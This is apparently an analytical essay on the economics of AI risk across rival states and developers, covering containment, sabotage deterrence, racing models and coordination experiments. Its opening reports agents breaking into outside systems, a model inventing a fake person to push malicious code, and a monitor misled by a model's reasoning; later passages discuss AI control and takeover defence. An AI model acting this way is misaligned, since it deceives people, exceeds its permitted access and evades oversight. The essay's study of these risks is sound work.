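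A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is further evidence that containment is only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the test from the company's own cases because the institute had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. In its report, which Willison quotes, the institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two exercises. In the worst, Mythos 5 tried to persuade a stranger to accept malicious code and invented a second person to vouch for it. The attempt failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. If it had succeeded, the American and British governments might have disagreed about which of them was responsible, because British officials were using an American model.

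### How much do limited incidents tell us?

The damage in all these cases was small, even though they involved some of the world's most capable AI systems. The victims lost staff time, some private data and a few records. The agents were trying to get test answers or spending statistics, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they were doing.

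The developers could also still stop their models, at least once they knew about the problem. OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face breach within days of tracing it to them. But OpenAI took nearly two months to record the Australian breach, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. Several of the intrusions ended because the model stopped or ran out of time, before its developer knew about them. A system that kept going until someone noticed could have done far more damage, even if its developer could switch it off.

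The developers had switched off safeguards in many of these tests, so the results are weaker evidence about the models that the public uses. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. That is reassuring about developers who keep such filters on, but less so about developers who have none or about open-weight models. However, one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

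In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff compares the Hugging Face breach to the unproven theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. He grants that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and that the models did no serious harm, but warns that the race between the United States and China could create "hazards that no country can contain". One company contained the breach within days, so it was not such a hazard itself. Rogoff's warning is about what more capable systems might do, and the Australian case gives it some support, because it seems that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew for almost two months that there was anything to contain.

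## Can a state protect itself against another state's failure?

A government that can't make foreign developers careful can still try to limit the harm their failures do within its borders. This self-protection is the purpose of the inner wall that Brooks added to Hirshleifer's island.

### The price of an inner wall

Brooks makes the island a square and divides it between two residents, one owning the western half and the other the eastern half. Each has one full side and two half-sides of coast to defend, or two side-lengths in total. Enclosing the whole plot takes a third side-length of wall, along the border. This inner wall raises the owner's costs by half, but the height of the neighbour's wall then no longer matters to that owner.

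In the earlier example, the nervous resident valued successive metres of wall at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the calm resident valued them at 6, 4 and 2, and each paid 3 per metre on the coast. If enclosing the whole plot cost 4.5 per metre of height, the nervous resident would build to 3 metres and gain 10.5 after costs, whatever the neighbour did. If both residents build 2 metres on the coast alone, the nervous one gains 12, so enclosing the plot isn't worthwhile. But if the neighbour stops at 1 metre, the nervous resident gains only 7 from the coastal wall, and enclosing the plot becomes the better choice.

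Once an inner wall is affordable, the two residents can have different levels of protection, and the weakest-link rule no longer applies to the island. Building together may still be cheaper, because a joint wall covers only four side-lengths. If the nervous resident encloses the western half, and the other shelters behind the inner wall and builds only along the coast of the eastern half, their walls cover five. The next table shows the two residents' combined gains after costs, assuming the indifferent neighbour values the first metre at 2 and any further metres at 0.

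| Arrangement | With the calm neighbour | With an indifferent neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds only on the coast | 16 | 0 |
| The nervous resident encloses the plot | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| They share one coastal wall of the best height | 18 | 8 |

The shared wall is best with the calm neighbour but wasteful with the indifferent one, because half of it protects someone who hardly wants protection. Brooks likewise finds that private walls can beat a joint one when the neighbour cares little about flooding. A state whose rival is indifferent to AI risk might therefore do better to protect itself than to pay for the rival's safety, provided that such protection exists at a reasonable price. In the wall example, if enclosing the plot cost more than 10 per metre, the nervous resident wouldn't build even the first metre and would depend on the neighbour again.

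Some parties can protect themselves when others can't. Convoys in the Second World War sailed at the speed of their slower ships, but Brooks points out that the liner Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort because it was fast enough to avoid German submarines. A rich state with good security engineers may also be able to protect itself.

### Inner walls against a foreign AI system

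No single measure would enclose a country against AI, because the harm could arrive through computer networks, disease, trade or war.

| Measure | What it can block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened networks | Break-ins, and copies of a runaway system on domestic computers | Disease, war and damage to trading partners |
| Faster patching | Attacks through known software flaws | Unknown flaws, stolen passwords and deceived staff |
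| Biological defences | The spread of an engineered disease | Infections before a treatment is ready, and all digital attacks |
| Reserves of essential services | Long losses of power, payments or communications | Stolen data, disease and any failure that outlasts the reserves |
| Limits on foreign models | Faults in imported systems | Intrusion by systems that nobody invited |
| Aligned AI used for defence | Possibly any of these harms | Attacks it is too weak, too slow or not permitted to stop |

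The break-ins of 2026 give some idea of what network defences can do. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents through its own monitoring and contained them before it knew whose they were. But patching would not have stopped Google's model, which got in by guessing passwords or using credentials that were already public. Patching is also slow in critical infrastructure, because a power company, for example, can't easily switch off its control system to update it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this "patch lag", the time that known flaws remain unrepaired, favours attackers. Unlike a sea wall, a patch to widely used software can also protect people in other countries.

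Governments could also prepare for attacks that get through. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, advises infrastructure operators to keep manual or older systems they can return to if AI becomes untrustworthy. These systems cost money to maintain and are less efficient. Jackson also wants data centres to be able to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's. At present, data centre operators may struggle to tell which customer's system is causing the trouble.

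A state could start limiting foreign models by adapting Jackson's advice to companies that let other firms' AI agents into their systems. A company might cap the number of orders an agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't become thousands of orders. A government could go further and bar foreign models from hospitals or the power grid. That would deal with the faulty medical chatbot in Tran's example, but the country would lose whatever the foreign model did better. A ban would not have protected Services Australia, which had never given OpenAI's agent permission to enter the non-public part of its portal.

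Biological defence is probably the hardest. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as currently strongly favouring the attacker. The possible defences it lists include disease surveillance, faster vaccine design and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A state can screen orders placed with its own suppliers, but a pathogen made abroad would still reach it. Isolation might not help for long either. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a society that divides itself into cells of 5 million people to slow an engineered virus, but a sufficiently clever AI could respond with a virus that birds carry.

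This example points to a weakness in the comparison with a sea wall, because an intelligent adversary, unlike water, looks for gaps. France built the Maginot Line along its border with Germany, and the German army invaded through Belgium. Self-protection should therefore work better against accidents, such as a faulty export or an agent that accidentally enters the wrong network, than against a system that is trying to do harm and can choose its route.

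Still, an effective defence would cover cases that alignment techniques can't. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another forum post, points out that if people could stop a superintelligent system when it tried to do harm, it would not matter who had built it or why. The same defences would work against a misaligned system, a rogue state's weapon or an open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed.

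### Resilience as a national advantage

A state can have reasons to protect itself that are unrelated to catastrophe. Jackson argues that governments treat AI too much as a sprint to the most capable system. The winner then has to run a marathon, in which it gains the benefits of AI and suffers the harm from accidents year after year. A country that handles accidents better could overtake one that got the technology first.

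Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs from AI are 5% lower than the winner's. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each of them benefits of 100 a year. The winner's costs are 98, for a net benefit of 2, and the runner-up's are 93.1, for a net benefit of 6.9. Even if the winner has a ten-year head start, the runner-up overtakes it in total net benefit about four years after starting. But this result depends on costs that nearly cancel the benefits. If the winner's costs were only 20 a year, its head start would be worth 800, and the runner-up would gain on it by only 1 a year, taking 800 years to catch up.

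The argument also depends on how far incidents spread. Jackson describes four futures, all with large benefits from AI but with increasing costs:

- In the mildest, most incidents stay within one company, and little or no damage crosses borders.
- In the second, costs approach the benefits, and larger incidents may spread beyond the companies or countries that first adopted the technology.
- In the third, costs exceed the benefits, and damage spreads through whole industries and nations, possibly across several countries.
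- In the worst, incidents caused by others hit everyone again and again, and a country without protection might not survive.

Resilience is useful in all four but matters most in the last two. Jackson sets aside human extinction and other extreme outcomes, without claiming that they are impossible, so the paper is about harm that crosses borders but that a well-prepared country can survive. For such harm, Jackson expects that a country protected against accidents in competing nations could gain a real advantage over them. A government that agreed might prefer to improve its own defences and let a careless rival suffer the consequences, a motive that the weakest-link argument overlooks.

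Resilience also has a practical advantage, because most of it works without anyone knowing who caused the incident. A hospital with a backup system can keep treating patients before the source is identified, which can be hard to do. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly identifying the source was one of their main needs in shaping an international response.

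However, self-protection has a weakest-link problem of its own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, scholars worried that companies would not invest in security if they expected a less careful supplier or customer to expose them to damage anyway. Jackson thinks the same is likely with AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats the ability to withstand failures as a public good in its own right. Many people benefit from it, but the burden falls on those who have to slow development, restrict use of their systems or pay for standby capacity. Mengesha also cites experiments, modelled on climate negotiations, in which players stopped contributing enough when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay.

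The domestic version of this problem is easier to solve because a government can require every power company in its territory to meet a minimum standard and can inspect each one. It has no such authority over a foreign AI developer.

### Could aligned systems hold off a misaligned one?

If AI systems became far better than people at hacking or designing pathogens, human defenders would probably be too slow, and the defence would have to rely on AI as well. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is optimistic about such a defence, arguing in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that the damage a hostile power can do depends on its strength relative to others. If North Korea had existed 200 years ago with its present weapons, it might have ruled the world. Today it is poor and isolated, and stronger states keep it in check.

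Barak applies the same reasoning to computing power, which he uses as a rough measure of intelligence. Some of it will go to attackers, some to defenders and most of the rest to ordinary business. More intelligent systems may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more, so defenders with a large enough advantage in resources should stay ahead. He also expects that aligned systems, if they dominate, would discover dangerous technologies first and leave people time to prepare. In a reply to a critic, he compares the lead defenders need to the large gap between the United States and North Korea, not the one between the United States and Russia.

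The critic, commenting below the essay, doubted that a general advantage was enough. Superintelligent systems might compress a century of technological progress into five years, producing many new ways to kill people, and the defenders would have to counter each one in time. With ten such technologies and a 5% chance of failing against each, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%, as it was for ten independent developers. Some defences may also be beyond the defenders' abilities, however motivated they are. People in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid, although stopping one is possible in principle.

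*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls a similar argument the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, then the defence as a whole fails. Excellent network security, for example, doesn't stop a pathogen. The theorem is true almost by definition, but it corrects a common way of thinking about layers of protection. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks will let through one in a thousand if every attack has to pass all three and the layers fail independently, but one in ten if an attack has to pass only one of them.

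The post also notes that an aligned system would have to obey the law, while a misaligned one could steal money, break into data centres and blackmail people. Borders make this worse, because an AI system working for the police could act only on its own state's territory, and one working for the army might start a war if it attacked computers abroad. The foreign owner of a runaway system would readily give permission if it wanted help, but it might not believe that the system was dangerous, or might want it to take over. A lawful defender would, however, have the help of governments and the public, and open access to money and staff. The post leaves open which side would have the advantage overall.

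Making a guardian safe also conflicts with making it effective. Dynomight considers several common ideas for controlling an AI system. A system with limited abilities would lose to one without the limits. One that only answered questions couldn't act against an attacker, and one confined to a sealed computer couldn't stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. Any restriction that makes the guardian slower or less well informed gives an advantage to a developer who leaves it out.

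Barak's argument suggests that a state can partly protect itself by having more computing power than the attacker. If safety measures halve what a guardian can do with a given amount of computing power, defenders with ten times as much as the attacker still have a fivefold advantage. Extra computing power can make up for restrictions that slow the guardian down, such as added checks on its reasoning, but not for restrictions that forbid a necessary action or require human approval of every step when an attack lasts seconds.

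The defending AI systems must also be aligned themselves. Another commenter on Barak's essay expected different systems to become misaligned for the same reasons. If developers share a flaw, the defending systems may have it too. Defence by AI is therefore most promising when developers' failures are independent and aligned systems control far more computing power than misaligned ones. The weakest-link rule also fits AI risk least well when failures are independent.

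Dynomight sees three ways out of the conflict between safety and effectiveness. Safe systems might prove as capable as unsafe ones, or the guardian AI might have a lead that nobody could close. If neither happens, its owners would have to order it to stop anyone else from building a rival system. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control very advanced AI will probably try something like this, even if it is risky, because they will fear what others might do with systems that obey orders. People in other countries could find such a guardian as alarming as the danger it was meant to prevent.

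### Sabotage

States could stop a rival's AI project without a superintelligent guardian. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter dangerous projects by threatening to disable them, and think the major powers already tend toward this arrangement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that if one state rushes to build a superintelligent system, it may come to dominate the others, or it may lose control of the system and endanger them. Other states have reason to prevent both, and sabotage is relatively easy. They could recruit insiders, hack the project or damage it during the long period of construction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalation from cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. A state that expects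 sabotage has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that would delay superintelligence and prevent many losses of control, without years of treaty negotiations.

The threat of sabotage has to be credible. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 to the state that completes it. A government that ignores the danger to everyone else will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 80%. If the saboteurs would also destroy other property worth 60, a chance above 50% is enough to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention threats against assets unrelated to AI for this purpose.

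Sabotage differs from both defence and help in who sets the level of risk. On Anarchia, the resident who cares least about flooding determines how safe everyone is. Under MAIM, any rival that finds a project intolerable can disable it, so the most worried state with the means to act sets the limit. Sabotage doesn't require the builder to share that state's fears, whereas a gift of alignment techniques does nothing if the recipient sees no need to use them.

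But the worried state has to know about the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers such a regime stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing, though states could improve both abilities. MAIM therefore works better against a huge data centre than against a careless company that nobody is watching or an open-weight model that has already spread. Corrupting a rival's model could even make a loss of control more likely if the rival failed to notice and used the model anyway.

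The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if the important decision makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't heard. A government that had never accepted the rules of MAIM might see an attack on its data centre as the start of a war and retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Even governments that accepted the rules could disagree about when a project had become dangerous enough to attack.

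*Against racing to AGI* adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so that risk doesn't show that deterrence is worse than racing. It is a stronger objection to deterrence when the alternative is for a state to harden its own networks or help a rival, since neither requires an attack. A stalemate lasting years could also make alignment harder, because states might want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals, and training systems for that role could encourage those systems to seek power.

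## Does a careless rival make a developer more careful or less?

A developer that tests its models or monitors its agents lowers the chance that its own system will fail, but not the chance that a rival's will. If the rival's failure could ruin the developer anyway, those precautions are worth less to it, so one careless developer may make others careless too. A race for a large prize can add to the pressure to take fewer precautions.

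### Care that covers only one's own failures

In December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The suitcase came from Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, used baggage transfers to ask whether firms will protect themselves enough when their safety also depends on other firms. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but at the time only El Al also screened bags arriving from other airlines.

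Their model also applies to AI. Suppose two developers would each lose 100 in a disaster. A careless developer has a 20% chance of failing, and a careful one never fails. Either developer's failure destroys both, so even a careful developer faces a 20% chance of destruction if its rival is careless. The two failures are independent, and a developer can be destroyed only once.

If the rival is careful, taking care removes a 20% chance of losing 100, so it is worth 20. If the rival is careless, there is a 20% chance that the developer's care makes no difference, because the rival's failure destroys it anyway. Care is then worth only 80% of 20, or 16. If care costs 18, each developer can expect these total costs, including the cost of care, with the row developer's first:

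| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer careful** | 18, 18 | 38, 20 |
| **Developer careless** | 20, 38 | 36, 36 |

As in the two-player contribution game, each developer does best to match the other. If both are careful, a developer that stopped taking care would raise its own loss from 18 to 20. If both are careless, a developer that started taking care alone would raise its own loss from 36 to 38. Both situations are therefore stable, although both developers would be far better off if both were careful.

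A careless rival changes a developer's decision only if care costs between 16 and 20. Below 16, the developer takes care whatever its rival does. Above 20, it never takes care, even though both developers would be better off if both took care at any cost below 36. If care costs one developer 12 and its rival 25, the first will take care even though its rival does not.

With only two developers, the effect is fairly small. It grows with the number of careless rivals if each one can destroy everybody, as an infected computer can infect a whole network. Care is worth 6.6 against five careless rivals and 2.1 against ten. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of care approaches zero as the number of careless neighbours rises. Baggage is different because a bomb can explode only once. With more airlines, each dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline, so care would remain worth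 about 16.

The effect also grows if developers fail for the same reasons. If two careless developers would fail in exactly the same conditions, as under the strict weakest-link rule, neither gains anything by being careful alone, because the rival's system would still fail whenever its own would have.

### How spillover changes the choice

In this example, a rival's failure always destroys the developer too. If it destroyed the developer only half the time, care would be worth 18 against a careless rival, equal to what the developer gives up by taking care. If it never did, care would be worth 20 whatever the rival did, and both developers would take care.

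Spillover therefore makes a developer less careful in two ways. The developer ignores the harm its own failure does to others, as we saw with the builder's government. It also gains less from being careful if another developer's failure may destroy it anyway. The second effect would remain even if the developer cared only about itself and understood the danger perfectly.

The result reverses for precautions that also block harm from others. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, which a person has more reason to get when fewer of the people around them are vaccinated. Similarly, a careless rival could lead a state to spend more on its own defences while its developers spend less on making their systems safe. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) criticises several models for assuming that people can reduce only the risk they create themselves, when in practice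 they also help to secure one another.

### What liability would have to do

Kunreuther and Heal treat care as all or nothing. Varian lets each party choose how much effort to make, and finds that the aggregation rule determines which party sets the level of effort.

| Rule | Who sets the level | What liability would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summation ("total effort") | The party with the most to gain per unit of cost, while the others free ride | Charge the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply for everyone else's losses |
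| Weakest-link | The party with the least to gain per unit of cost | Set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it |
| Best-shot | The party with the most to gain per unit of cost, while the others free ride | The same as under the summation rule |

Under the summation and best-shot rules, a careless rival doesn't make other developers less careful, but the developer that does the safety work may not be the one that can do it at the lowest cost. Suppose one developer would gain 100 from a safe system and pays 10 for each unit of effort, while another would gain 20 and pays 4. The first does the work because it gains more per unit of cost, although the second could do the same work for less than half as much. Making the second developer pay for the first's losses after a failure would give it a reason to take over the work.

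This kind of strict liability, which applies however careful the party was, fails under the weakest-link rule. The system needs everyone's effort, and a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to make any. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a party that falls below it pays the other's losses.

On Anarchia, the best height for the nervous and calm residents together was 3 metres, but the calm one wanted to stop at 2. If a court made 3 metres the standard, the calm resident could save 3 by leaving out the last metre but would lose 2 in protection and owe the nervous resident at least 6, so building it would be cheaper. Each resident would also know from the standard what to expect of the other, though Varian notes that lower equilibria would still exist.

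Negligence rules could work for break-ins like those of 2026, after which companies could still pay damages and courts could still order them to. After a global catastrophe, there might be no companies able to pay or courts able to enforce payment. Even after smaller disasters, finding out who caused the damage can be slow. At Lockerbie, forensic experts needed many months to trace the bag. Kunreuther and Heal also consider a fine for failing to take precautions, which a government can collect before anything goes wrong. In the two-developer example, any fine above 2 would make it cheaper for a developer to take precautions even if its rival is careless.

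### Racing to the precipice

Carelessness saves a developer money, which is the only benefit considered so far. In a race, it may also help the developer win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is larger, capability matters more in the race and reducing safety matters less.

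A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, so none has a reason to skimp on safety. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε (the Greek letter epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

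s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With µ at 2, full hostility and five teams, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If hostility falls by half, s rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

The next table applies the model's formulas with µ at 2.

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
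|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk here because a team bears the consequences of cutting corners only if it wins. With five ignorant teams, extra danger in a team's system matters to that team in the one case in five when it would have won anyway. The extra chance of winning it gets by cutting corners doesn't shrink in the same way as the number of teams grows.

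Information raises the risk because teams learn from it when they need to take chances. A team that learns it is weak knows that it can win only by being less safe than the others. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With full hostility and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would have reason to reduce its own safety and overtake it.

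There are exceptions. When skill matters a great deal (high µ) and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. With µ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When hostility and µ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own. But in this model, it is never safer than when teams know no capabilities at all, including their own.

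That doesn't make secrecy a good policy, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a longer lead before its rival notices and responds. Real developers can also change their plans during a race, so this model seems the better guide, provided they can recognise a rival's restraint.

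### A disaster for one or for all

In a simpler race, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. A careless developer always beats a careful one, and if both are careful or both are careless, each wins half the time. A careful winner's system is safe, but a careless winner's has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each victim loses 100. The table shows what a developer can expect on average.

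| | Disaster strikes only the winner | Disaster strikes both |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 |
| Careless against a careful rival | 40 | 40 |
| Careful against a careless rival | 0 | −30 |
| Both careless | 20 | 5 |

A developer has a stronger incentive to match a rival's carelessness when a disaster would strike both of them. If the rival is careful, a developer loses 10 by being careless, whether or not the rival would share the disaster. If the rival is careless, the developer gains 20 by being careless too when disaster would strike only the winner, and 35 when it would strike both. The gain is larger in the shared case because the developer faces a 30% chance of disaster whichever careless developer wins, so matching the rival adds no danger and gives the developer an even chance at the prize.

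If disaster strikes only the winner, the other developer may even get the prize when the winner fails. In that case, a developer facing a careless rival has an expected payoff of 30 if it stays careful and 26 if it becomes careless too, so it does better to stay careful and wait for the rival to fail. This strategy doesn't work if the rival's failure would ruin both developers.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines a race with the weakest-link rule. Each player decides how far to loosen the limits on its technology. Looser limits make the player more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. The loosest limits determine the danger, so a player with tighter ones is less likely to win and makes nobody safer. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same limits, and the player who values winning most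 determines how strict those limits can be.

The danger can be very high even if nobody values the prize much. In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as the loss from a catastrophe. If loosening its limits by 10% multiplies a developer's odds of beating a single rival by about 17, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 42%. If it multiplies them by only 1.3, the chance is about 7%.

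Polborn finds that two players are the most dangerous number when the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. In the more competitive version of the example, ten players would face a 21% chance of catastrophe, compared with 42% for two. This is the opposite of the usual result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only the winner's safety counts. Under Polborn's weakest-link rule, a player that takes a risk endangers itself whether or not it wins. Adding rivals does not reduce that danger, but makes a slight advantage less likely to win the prize. Whether more developers make a race more reckless therefore depends on whether a losing developer's system can still cause a catastrophe.

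*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from the shared danger. It models three AI companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe at one would destroy what all three have at stake. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when they race, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. That chance would fall to 33% if each company counted all the danger its own research adds, including the danger to the others; to 12% if speed didn't affect who won the prize; and to 6% with both changes. When Gan assumes a starting chance of 25% instead, the shared danger accounts for slightly more of the problem than the prize does.

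In Gan's model with three companies, if one almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. When one slows down only slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each would keep without winning. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

### Racing when the risk is only one's own

Competition can make developers careless even without any spillover. Suppose that in the two-developer race, a disaster harms only the winner, and the chance that a careless system causes one is 10% instead of 30%. Against a careful rival, a developer can now expect 80 if it is careless and 50 if it is careful. Both therefore become careless, and each ends up with 40 on average instead of 50. Each hoped to win more often by being careless, but when both are careless, their chances of winning are equal again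 and they still bear the extra risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this kind of race with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The design follows earlier models such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which the setback is also personal.

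Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%, and not significantly less often than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But players were much more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and they tended to choose less safely when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and the evidence on falling behind is weaker. The opponent's unsafe choices did not endanger the player, so shared danger can't explain why players copied them.

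### What the models leave out

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no customers, reputation or regulator. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two equal powers, assumes that neither side can affect how fast safety improves. Real developers can spend more on safety, and they may have commercial reasons to do so.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes one such reason. Other people may find out that a developer has ignored safety, in which case nobody adopts its products and they earn nothing. In the race with a 10% chance of disaster, a one-in-three chance of losing the prize this way would leave a careless developer no better off than a careful one against a careful rival. That chance is fairly modest, so outside testing could have a considerable effect if customers acted on the results.

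Customers also want systems that work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. An agency suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would be most profitable for their industry, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit.

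For mistakes like these, a careless rival can give a developer reason to take more care. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers are poor at judging. They can compare how often two chatbots give bad advice, but a system that might escape control can work well for them until it escapes. A developer whose customers reward reliability may therefore become very good at preventing everyday errors without becoming much less likely to lose control.

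Regulators could reward the kind of care that developers lack, but developers may respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, requiring each company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. That leaves no computing power for customers, which is possible only because the companies in the model gain nothing from serving them, so real companies would probably increase capability research less. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it could lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

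## Can rivals reach a high level of safety without an enforcer?

If each of two developers would take care as long as the other did, they need only confidence in each other, not an inspector or a court. But the payoff table for the weakest-link game showed that the outcome where everyone contributes and the outcome where nobody does are both stable. Theory alone can't tell us which one real people will reach, so economists have paid people to play such games.

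### Pairs and crowds in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer paired up students and let each buy units of a shared good. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player, and each further unit was worth 5 cents less than the one before. A unit cost its buyer 82 cents, so the fourth was worth buying (85 cents) but the fifth was not (80 cents). In theory, under the best-shot rule, one player should buy all four units and earn 42 cents, while the other should pay nothing and earn $3.70. Under the weakest-link rule, both should buy four. The students behaved roughly as predicted, with a lot of free riding under the best-shot rule and little under the weakest-link rule.

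Larger groups did much worse. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each privately choose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each of ten rounds, the players learned the lowest number but not who had chosen it.

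In the first round 31% of the players chose 7, but none of the seven groups had a lowest number above 4. By the fourth round the lowest number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth 72% of the players chose 1. When participants played with one fixed partner instead, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

The students understood that 7 was best for everyone. When effort cost nothing, nearly all chose it, and when the cost returned, they chose lower numbers again. Crawford (1991) concludes in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the patterns seem to come from players' uncertainty about what others will do.

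As in the contribution game, players need more confidence in each other as the group grows. If everyone chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 makes sense for a player who is more than 50% sure that a single partner will also choose 7, but a player with 14 others has to be about 95% sure of each one.

### Messages and gradual growth

Later experimenters found ways to avoid the collapse. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine play a similar game, but each player could first message the others the number they intended to choose. The messages were free and nobody had to keep to them, yet these groups reached much higher levels than groups that couldn't communicate.

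Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs, which coordinate easily, and slowly added players until there were 12. Groups that began with 12 fell to the lowest level. Some of the groups that grew stayed well above it when newcomers had seen how the earlier members played, but newcomers who hadn't seen this brought the level down. For AI, this suggests starting with an agreement between two or three developers and admitting others once it has a history.

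### When each side's costs are secret

The students knew how much everyone stood to gain, but a developer may not know how much safety costs its rival. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, study the effect of this kind of private information. In a simple case from their 2011 draft, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, a level of safety G is worth G − G²/2 to each player, so the marginal value of safety is 1 − G. Each player knows only its own cost per unit of effort, c. If a player were sure the others would match it, it would choose a level of 1 − c.

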